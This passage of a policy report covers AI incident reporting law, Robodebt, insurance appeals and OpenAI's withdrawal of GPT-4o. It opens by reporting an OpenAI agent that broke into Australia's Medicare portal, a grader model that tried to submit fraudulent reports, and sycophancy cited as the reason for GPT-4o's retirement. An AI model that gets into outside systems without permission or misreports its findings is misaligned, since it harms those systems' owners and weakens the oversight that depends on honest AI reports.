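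OpenAI can publish only the incidents it finds, and it relies partly on other AI models to find them. In the hospital bed case, an automated grader, a model that scores another model's work, did not consistently flag the break-in. In the most recent of the 19 cases, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should help, though outsiders can't easily check how much.

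Voluntary disclosure can also make an honest company look worse than a silent one. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic's answer may well be true, but a developer that had searched less thoroughly could have given the same answer in good faith, and one that had not searched at all might never have been asked to appear.

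### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights.

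California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 requires these developers to report any "critical safety incident". This means death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model. It also means harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage), or a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's closely, but set a shorter reporting deadline.

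| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
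| Who receives the report | National regulator | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Must the developer tell affected people? | No | No | No | No |
| Can affected people complain? | Yes, under Article 85 | Yes, under Article 85 | They can report an incident to the state but can't sue under the reporting rules | They can't sue under the Act |
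| In force in December 2026? | In practice, no | Yes, since August 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 | No, from January 2027 |

In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, including the article on human oversight. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The EU did not change the date of Article 73, but the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk. Until those apply, providers have in practice nothing to report under Article 73.

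Since August 2026, Article 85 has allowed any person or organisation to complain to a national regulator if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. Complainants don't have to show that they were harmed themselves, so a consumer association can complain as a representative objector. The regulator must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not guarantee complainants a decision or a remedy. People can use it only if they already know enough to suspect a breach, and Article 73 would not give them that information because its reports go to regulators.

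The GDPR does better at informing the people affected. A company that suffers a personal data breach must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, and it must also tell the people concerned when the breach puts them at high risk. Neither the AI Act nor the two American laws require companies to tell people affected by AI incidents. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a resident who asked for one could be refused. The state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

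The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered most of these duties, even if Australia had copied them. Nobody died or was hurt, the damage was far below California's threshold for catastrophe, and an internal research agent is not a high-risk system on the EU market. Article 55 comes closest to covering the breach. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. Whether this intrusion was serious enough is debatable, and the report would have gone to EU authorities rather than the Australian government.

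A deadline would also have solved only part of the problem, because it runs from when the company finds out. If OpenAI had faced New York's 72-hour limit from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the breach. California's 15-day limit would have made it 69 days. Both are shorter than the actual 83 days, but neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found out. To shorten those, the law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, not just report incidents.

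### What public databases and voluntary reports miss

Several groups keep public records of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and editors decide which to include. AIAAIC, a similar collection, relies on volunteers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to pick out incidents from news articles.

These databases show the kinds of things that go wrong, and a developer can check them to see whether a product like the one they are planning has already failed elsewhere. But most entries begin with a journalist, so the databases contain what journalists find out about and think worth a story. They will almost certainly include a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, but may never include a benefits system that wrongly rejects a few hundred people who each assume the mistake was their own. The Medicare breach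 could not have appeared in any of them before September, since nobody outside OpenAI knew about it.

A count of entries also cannot show whether AI is becoming safer. The number could rise because there are more incidents, because more people use AI, or because newspapers report more of them. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many incidents there were in total and how much people used each system.

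Medicine has decades of experience with the same problem. Most countries ask doctors to report suspected side effects of drugs, and regulators use these reports to spot dangers that trials were too small to reveal. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured how many side effects go unreported. The studies found side effects by other means, such as monitoring patients closely, and compared the results with the reports that regulators had received. The median share that went unreported was 94%.

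At that rate, each report stands for about 17 side effects (1 / 0.06). In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of side effects went unreported, so one report could stand for anywhere from about six side effects to 50. A hospital that became more diligent about reporting could therefore send in several times as many reports without its patients suffering any more side effects. Even in the studies that looked at particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% went unreported.

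The 94% figure does not transfer to AI, so it can't be used to infer that OpenAI's 19 cases stand for more than 300. Doctors have to recognise a side effect in a patient who may be ill for other reasons, and then find time to fill in a form. An AI developer has logs that software can search, so it could in principle notice far more. But a doctor has little to lose by reporting a drug company's product, while a developer that reports its own model risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. In AI as in medicine, a low count of voluntary reports is very weak evidence of how much is going wrong.

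Voluntary reporting has still been useful. A few reports of a very rare illness among people taking the same new drug can be enough to start an investigation, even if doctors missed most of the cases. Reports of AI incidents may work the same way when the failure is unusual. One published account of an agent breaking into a statistics portal is enough to make other developers search their logs for similar incidents, as Anthropic did.

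### The case against broad duties

Reporting takes up the time of people who could be fixing the problem. *A harder target*, by geomastery, says a review by Australia's Home Affairs department conceded that compliance reporting draws scarce security staff away from improving defences and handling incidents. Looking for incidents is also expensive. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI has said reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day. A company that large can afford this, but a university or start-up that runs agents could not. This is a good reason to limit the duty by size, as California does for its heavier obligations, though a small developer's agent can break into a portal just as well as a large one's.

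A broad duty could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Australia's privacy regulator, OAIC (2025), counted 211 data breach notifications in 2024 that the law had not required, or 18.6% of the total. It proposed a tool to help businesses work out when they need to report. That share seems manageable, but the rules on data breaches are older and clearer than any rule on AI incidents would be.

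The scale of AI training makes the worry more serious. Suppose a law required a report of every unauthorised action by an agent, and one run in a million contained such an action. The rate is invented, but OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and each billion would produce 1,000 reports. A regulator with a small staff would soon stop reading them carefully, just as a court may learn to ignore a judge who raises the alarm too often. A narrower duty, to report whenever an agent gets into someone else's system without permission, would have covered the Medicare breach and left out most of the minor cases.

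Premature disclosure is dangerous mainly when the report is public. If OpenAI had announced in August that its agent had found a way into the Medicare portal, other hackers could have looked for the same weakness before Services Australia repaired it. The released messages show that government staff also worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. Early findings may also be wrong, and a company that names the wrong agency or overstates what its agent took will cause needless alarm.

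These are strong reasons to delay an announcement, but they don't justify failing to tell the victim. OpenAI could have warned Services Australia privately in August, and the agency could have closed the hole a month earlier. A company also doesn't need to finish its investigation first. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report and follow it with a full one, which is close to what OpenAI now says it should have done.

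A harder problem is that punishing companies for what they report gives them a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a developer that feared prosecution might search less or keep fewer records. Australia's review seems to have recognised this, since alongside mandatory reporting it recommended protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses. It modelled this protection on an existing rule that restricts how the government can use what companies tell it about cyber attacks. Such protection would encourage disclosure, but if it went too far it could also shield careless companies. The government could reduce that risk by protecting the contents of reports made promptly, while still penalising companies that fail to monitor their agents or hold back what they find.

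## Appealing against automated decisions: Robodebt and health insurance denials

People who receive a bill or a refusal usually know that something has happened, unlike most people affected by an AI incident. But they may still have to find out why, gather evidence and persuade the organisation to reverse the decision, often while it is in force. Services Australia, the agency whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent broke into, put hundreds of thousands of people in this position through Robodebt, a scheme it ran when it was called the Department of Human Services. Robodebt demanded money from current and former welfare recipients on evidence that could not legally support the debts.

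### How Robodebt worked

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers gave the tax office a single total for the year or for a stated period of employment. The department had compared these totals with its own records for years. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches, checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

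Under Robodebt, a mismatch became enough to presume a debt. A law blog, barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reproduces much of the overview from the public inquiry into the scheme, which describes these steps:

1. A computer compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
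3. If the person didn't reply, gave no acceptable explanation or agreed with the employer's figure, the computer spread the earnings evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit paid in that fortnight, the computer recorded an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or send debt collectors.

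Suppose that a person earned A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and lawfully claimed benefit from January to June. The employer gave the whole financial year as the period of employment. The computer would calculate:

A$26,000 / 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

The person now appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, when they earned nothing. Suppose also, with invented rates, that the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The computer would conclude that the person should have received A$400 less each time:

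13 × A$400 = A$5,200

With the penalty, the bill comes to A$5,720, although the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. If the employer had given the right dates, averaging would have produced A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing for the second half, so there would have been no debt.

These errors tended to go against the recipient. People mostly claim benefits when they are earning less than usual, so a yearly average overstates their income in the fortnights when they claim. A post on the policy blog Austaxpolicy summarising expert evidence to the inquiry gives students as an example, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

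### What recipients had to prove

Robodebt's recipients carried both the burden of objection and the burden of proof. Many never responded because the department wrote to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that, on those results, 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The department launched the full system anyway in September 2016. By late January 2017, it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

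Replying to the department's first letter could leave people as badly off as ignoring it. The department told them to confirm their employer's name and their total earnings, and many did so because the total was correct. It didn't warn them that it would then average that total, and it didn't explain the calculation in the debt notices either.

To disprove a debt, people needed payslips that could be five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help, and some people were ashamed to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits. Yet Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had legal power to obtain these records itself. The department could have avoided the errors far more easily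 than the recipients could. On Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning, that is a strong argument for leaving the burden with the department.

Staff trained in "behavioural insights" left the compliance team's phone number off the Robodebt letters so that people would have to respond online, which made it harder to get help.

The Royal Commission into Robodebt, which reported in July 2023, criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of making recipients show what they had earned long before. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Some families received debt notices at Christmas, and some people first heard of a debt from a collector. The Commission also knew of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

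*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, including A$746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people. Some of them had probably been overpaid, but averaging their income could not show which ones or how much they owed.

Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. The computer compared two numbers, divided one of them and applied fixed rules. In *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (Centre for Augmented Reasoning, 2023), the centre's director, Anton van den Hengel, argues that the scheme's problems came from human decisions applied at scale. That is a fair account of the cause, but automation allowed the department to go from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week.

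### Why successful appeals didn't stop the scheme

A recipient could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own, but during Robodebt they had to go through two internal reviews first. Officials also sometimes avoided making the formal "decision" that a person needed before they could appeal. Carney, a law professor who once sat on the tribunal, estimates that only one debt in 2,000 reached it, or about 400 in total.

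Around 210 tribunal rulings went against the scheme, and the government appealed none of them. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a ruling that might have applied to everyone. Instead, the department corrected the debt in each case and went on averaging other people's incomes. Because the tribunal didn't publish first-level rulings, most recipients couldn't know that others had already won with the same argument.

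The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have acted for all of them. But officials misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice they had received, and its 2017 report did not address whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

Two Federal Court cases ended the averaging in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. During the second, *Amato*, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averages alone, and eight days later the court declared the debt in *Amato* unlawful. The refunds followed in 2020, after victims brought a class action. In June 2026 the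 Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation.

### Appeals against US health insurance denials

In United States health insurance, people appeal more often and usually win. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, lets members choose a private plan known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay.

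Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they appealed against.

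Appeals are much rarer in the plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied claims for care from providers in the insurer's network. People appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of those appeals. People can sometimes take a failed appeal to an independent reviewer, but only 34% of marketplace customers in a 2023 survey knew they had this right.

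| | Share denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least partly | Share of all denials that could fail on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests before treatment, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests before treatment, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims after treatment, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

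The rows aren't directly comparable. Many marketplace denials concern duplicate claims, missing information or services the plan never covered, and only 5% of the reasons insurers gave were about medical necessity.

### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of Medicare Advantage denials are wrong. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone with a strong case, a persistent doctor or an expensive treatment at stake has more reason to appeal than someone who suspects that the insurer is right. The share of all denials that would fail on appeal is:

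Share = a × r + (1 − a) × s

Here a is the share of denials that people appeal, r is the share of those appeals that succeed, and s is the share of unappealed denials that would have been overturned on appeal. Nobody knows s, so each range in the table runs from the result at s = 0 to the result at s = 1. For Medicare Advantage, the share of all denials that would be overturned if every one were appealed ranges from about 9% to about 98%.

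An insurer's appeal and overturn rates are not enough to work out how many of its denials were wrong. In an invented example, two insurers each deny 1,000 patients and receive 115 appeals, of which 93 succeed, and the reviewers are always right. The first insurer wrongly denies 200 patients, of whom 93 appeal, along with 22 of the 800 it correctly denies. The second makes four times as many mistakes. It wrongly denies 800 patients, of whom 93 appeal, along with 22 of the 200 it correctly denies.

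Medicare figures suggest that the choice of which denials to appeal affects how often appeals succeed, but not always in the same way. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of those appeals, which would make sense if people appealed only the strongest cases. But among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate, at 51%.

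A patient's chance of winning also depends on the stage of the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses to reverse a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer. In 2022 the reviewer ruled for the patient in only 3% of these cases, according to The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. The insurers had already reversed most of the denials that patients were likely to win.

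A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. An insurer may also uphold its own denial when it should have reversed it.

The same problem affects *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit over algorithm-assisted denials. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer in Minnesota. They allege that it used nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, to override doctors and stop paying too early. The families put the tool's error rate at about 90%, the share of appeals that succeeded, but they also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. By those figures, nearly all of the denials are untested. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and doesn't decide coverage.

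In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families continue suing UnitedHealth for breach of contract and of its duty of good faith. The judge also excused them from first completing Medicare's multi-level appeals process. That shifted some of the burden off the families, because a patient who needs nursing care now may die before completing it.

An insurer or regulator could find the error rate without waiting for patients to complain, by having independent reviewers check a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. About 1,000 cases would be enough for a good estimate.

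### The case for relying on appeals

Checking every decision twice would be slow and expensive, and most of the effort would go into correct decisions. Medicare Advantage insurers approved over 90% of requests in full. They received about 470,000 appeals, less than 1% of all requests, and reviewing every denial would have meant nearly nine times as many reviews. Appeals also bring in information the first decision-maker may not have had, such as a doctor's account of why a cheaper treatment failed.

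Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and wrongly refuses 100 people. If 50 of them appeal, along with 100 people who were correctly refused, reviewers can correct 50 mistakes by looking at 150 cases. To find the other 50 mistakes, they would have to look at the remaining 9,850 cases. That extra work might be worth doing for decisions about nursing care but not for decisions about parking permits.

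This defence depends on errors being rare and on the people they hurt being able to object. It also works much better for isolated mistakes than for a fault in the rule itself. In Robodebt, the same unlawful calculation affected hundreds of thousands of people, so the department could never have caught up by correcting one debt at a time. It also did not save the effort it had hoped to, because when the online system failed it had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

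### What makes it possible to contest a decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a company or agency makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If the decision depends on a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The article doesn't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so whether it applies can depend on whether that human checks the machine's output or just accepts it.

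Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* explains that the US Constitution requires government agencies to give people understandable notice of a decision and a chance to object. The article reports on a workshop of officials, lawyers and technologists, where a woman with severe disabilities described trying to challenge an automated assessment of her care needs in Idaho. The workshop's organisers recommended that agencies plan for appeals before choosing a system, and reject any technique that makes a decision impossible to challenge. They also recommended letting people raise facts that the system leaves out. For example, if the law entitles an applicant to medically necessary care, the applicant should be able to show necessity in ways the software doesn't measure.

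Notice of a decision is of little use without the reasons for it. Carney reports that even the experienced barrister in the two Federal Court cases didn't know exactly how Robodebt worked. An official could have explained the averaging in two sentences, so the secrecy was a choice. Machine learning may make decisions harder to explain, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited how far companies can use that as an excuse. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right.

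People also need enough time to appeal, and they need the decision put on hold until the appeal is settled. Under Robodebt, current recipients had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began taking money from their benefits. The department's target for completing an internal review is 49 days, so on that timetable a person who asked for a review immediately could start losing money three weeks before getting an answer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it.

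Suspending a health insurance denial during an appeal is harder, because the insurer would have to pay for the treatment and might never get the money back if it won. Some patients would also appeal just to get treatment in the meantime. When care can't wait, a fast decision on the appeal is probably the best substitute.

Many people also need help to appeal. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the two court cases that ended the averaging, and few people with a debt of several thousand dollars could have paid for such a case themselves. Carney warns that nothing in Australian law would stop a future government from barring legal aid bodies from bringing such cases.

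### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

Australia has made it harder for an agency to lose appeals without wider scrutiny. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, can publish its important welfare rulings. Its president can refer a recurring problem to ministers, the agency concerned or a separate review council, and the agency has three months to report what it has done. Since 2025, public servants have also had a legal duty to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

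Carney thinks these reforms protect individuals who appeal reasonably well, but are too weak to correct errors that affect many people at once. If one wrong decision in 2,000 reaches the tribunal, a pattern may take a long time to emerge. The first referral, about how the department assigned earnings to payment periods, led to no inquiry, although the department had suspended recovery of the affected debts.

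Other changes mostly concern telling people when computers make decisions. From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must say in their privacy policies if they use computers to make decisions that could significantly affect people. Changes to the law on disability support are meant to ensure that people find out when a computer has made a decision about them. In December 2025, the employment department promised to involve staff in every decision to penalise a jobseeker, which makes the government responsible for some of the checking.

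In January 2026, the US government began testing AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare, in six states and for a limited set of services. Some states have passed laws intended to keep a human involved when insurers deny claims, but the Trump administration says state AI laws should not apply. Marketplace insurers had to start publishing figures on prior authorization by the end of March. KFF points out that the federal government has so far not used its data on denied claims to oversee insurers.

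Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, although the Royal Commission asked it to consider one. In July 2026 the government assigned its Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to enact the Commission's two main recommendations on automation, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports. The government is unlikely to support the bill while it works on its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

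The first recommendation would give people a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the system works, and would let independent experts examine its rules. The second would create a body to audit automated systems for fairness and bias, and that body could find errors even if nobody appealed.

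## Withdrawing AI models that people depend on

Robodebt's recipients could at least appeal, but people who rely on an AI model usually have no formal way to object when a company withdraws it. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it within days in response to complaints. It removed the model again in February 2026, despite months of protest.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

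Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. Model deprecation, the announced withdrawal of a model, normally gives people time to prepare, but Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that this one did not. When users reopened old conversations, ChatGPT continued them with the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Only developers could still use GPT-4o, through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

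Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some people had lost a way of working and others felt they had lost a companion. Platformer noted in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that they had no warning and seemingly no recourse. Their best opportunity to object came the next day, when OpenAI's Sam Altman answered questions about GPT-5 on Reddit. According to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025), users filled the session with complaints, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

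Altman promised that day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called it "a miss" not to have kept offering GPT-4o for a while. Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025) reported that people on the free plan could not get it back.

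### The retirement from ChatGPT

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using the model until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the improvements those users wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too on 11 March, 26 days after removing GPT-4o.

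The announcement did not give safety as a reason. But the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had failed to control the model's harmful effects and wanted to move people to safer models, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*. If that is right, users spent two weeks arguing about warmth and usage figures, and could not respond to the deciding concern, the model's safety, because they had not been told about it.

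Wu counted posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and found that they peaked around the model's retirement in February, at a higher level than in August. OpenAI retired the model anyway. The August protest probably succeeded because it came from many paying customers during a troubled product launch. By February, most of those customers had stopped using the model.

### What 0.1% of users means

Sherwood News put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week, and 0.1% of that is 800,000. The real number was probably lower, since OpenAI's 0.1% figure describes daily use and fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day than in a week. But even a quarter of that would be 200,000 people, a lot to give two weeks' notice. Some users responded by building their own versions of GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

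The percentage also says little about how many people preferred GPT-4o. Free users couldn't choose it, and paying users had to pick it from a menu because GPT-5 models were now the default. Suppose that 5% of users paid, an invented figure. The share of people choosing GPT-4o among those who were able to would then be:

0.1% / 5% = 2%

Someone who opened GPT-4o only on Sundays would also be missing from the count on the other six days. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. This gave people who valued GPT-4o for such conversations less reason to keep selecting it.

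GPT-4o's earlier popularity is just as hard to interpret. Willison observed that many people had stayed with it only because it was the default, and so had never tried newer models. Altman had said in August that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep GPT-4o. Selecting it every day therefore became a way to object to its removal, though probably few users knew that. OpenAI would have learned more by giving a sample of paying users a forced choice.

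### What the protesters wanted

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that people who think this way can only complain, and can't simply switch to a rival, because no other company can supply the same model.

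Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest. The data fit that explanation but can't prove it, because a person who complains about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to it.

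Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42% they asked for access to GPT-4o, in about 12% for fairer notice, transition periods or replacements, and in only 1% for compensation. So a large part of the protest was about how OpenAI had made the decision, and a longer, franker process might have addressed that part even if OpenAI had still withdrawn GPT-4o.

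These percentages are provisional because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how it classified people's reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder. Both studies cover only people who posted under a protest hashtag, so they can't show what other users thought.

Some people took the protest as evidence against the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes the view that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This may be true of some users, since people do defend things that harm them. But a company that applied this reasoning to all users could dismiss any objection, because it would treat silence as satisfaction and complaints as proof of the model's fault. It is better to measure how the model behaves. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment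 of several generations of GPT models, tested the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold. It concluded that the models differed, but not in empathy.

### How much notice people get

The notice that ChatGPT users receive still varies widely. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

Developers who build on AI models can rely on written withdrawal policies. For models in general use, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before an API shutdown, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. Specialised versions get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Both companies publish their schedules and email customers who are using a model due for withdrawal.

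| Model | Where | Announced | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, second removal | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days |
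| GPT-4o, last two dated versions | OpenAI's API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

Even professionals who read OpenAI's notices can struggle to find out when or why a model is being withdrawn. The last API versions of GPT-4o are getting about half of the six months' notice that OpenAI promises for models in general use, and its schedule doesn't explain why. A developer complained about this on OpenAI's developer forum and got no replies. Another reported an email about the shutdown of a speech model that was missing from the official schedule. A developer also pointed out that OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, which announced a long list of 2026 shutdowns, gave an October date for a model it had already shut down in March.

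Missing the notice affects people differently depending on how they use the model. ChatGPT automatically moves its users' conversations to a newer model, so they can carry on, perhaps without realising why the answers have changed. In the API, requests to a retired model fail, which is worse for a business on the day but can't go unnoticed.

Developers who see the notice still have to test the replacement. A newer model may be better at most tasks and still break a product that depends on a particular tone or format. OpenAI advises running typical requests through both models and comparing the outputs, speed and cost. Anthropic guarantees access to most of its current models for only about a year after release, so its customers can expect to repeat the testing about once a year.

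When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers who fine-tuned it, or trained it further on their own examples, lose their versions too. They will also find it harder to make new ones, because OpenAI is closing self-service fine-tuning to new jobs on 6 January 2027. Some developers may be able to pay for continued access to an old model, which OpenAI tells them to discuss with its sales team. A shutdown also affects the people who use a developer's product, but the emails about it go to the developer.

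ChatGPT users have continued to object to withdrawals. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6, and fans complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reported that other users were angry about losing ChatGPT voices they had grown used to.

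### Studies that nobody can repeat

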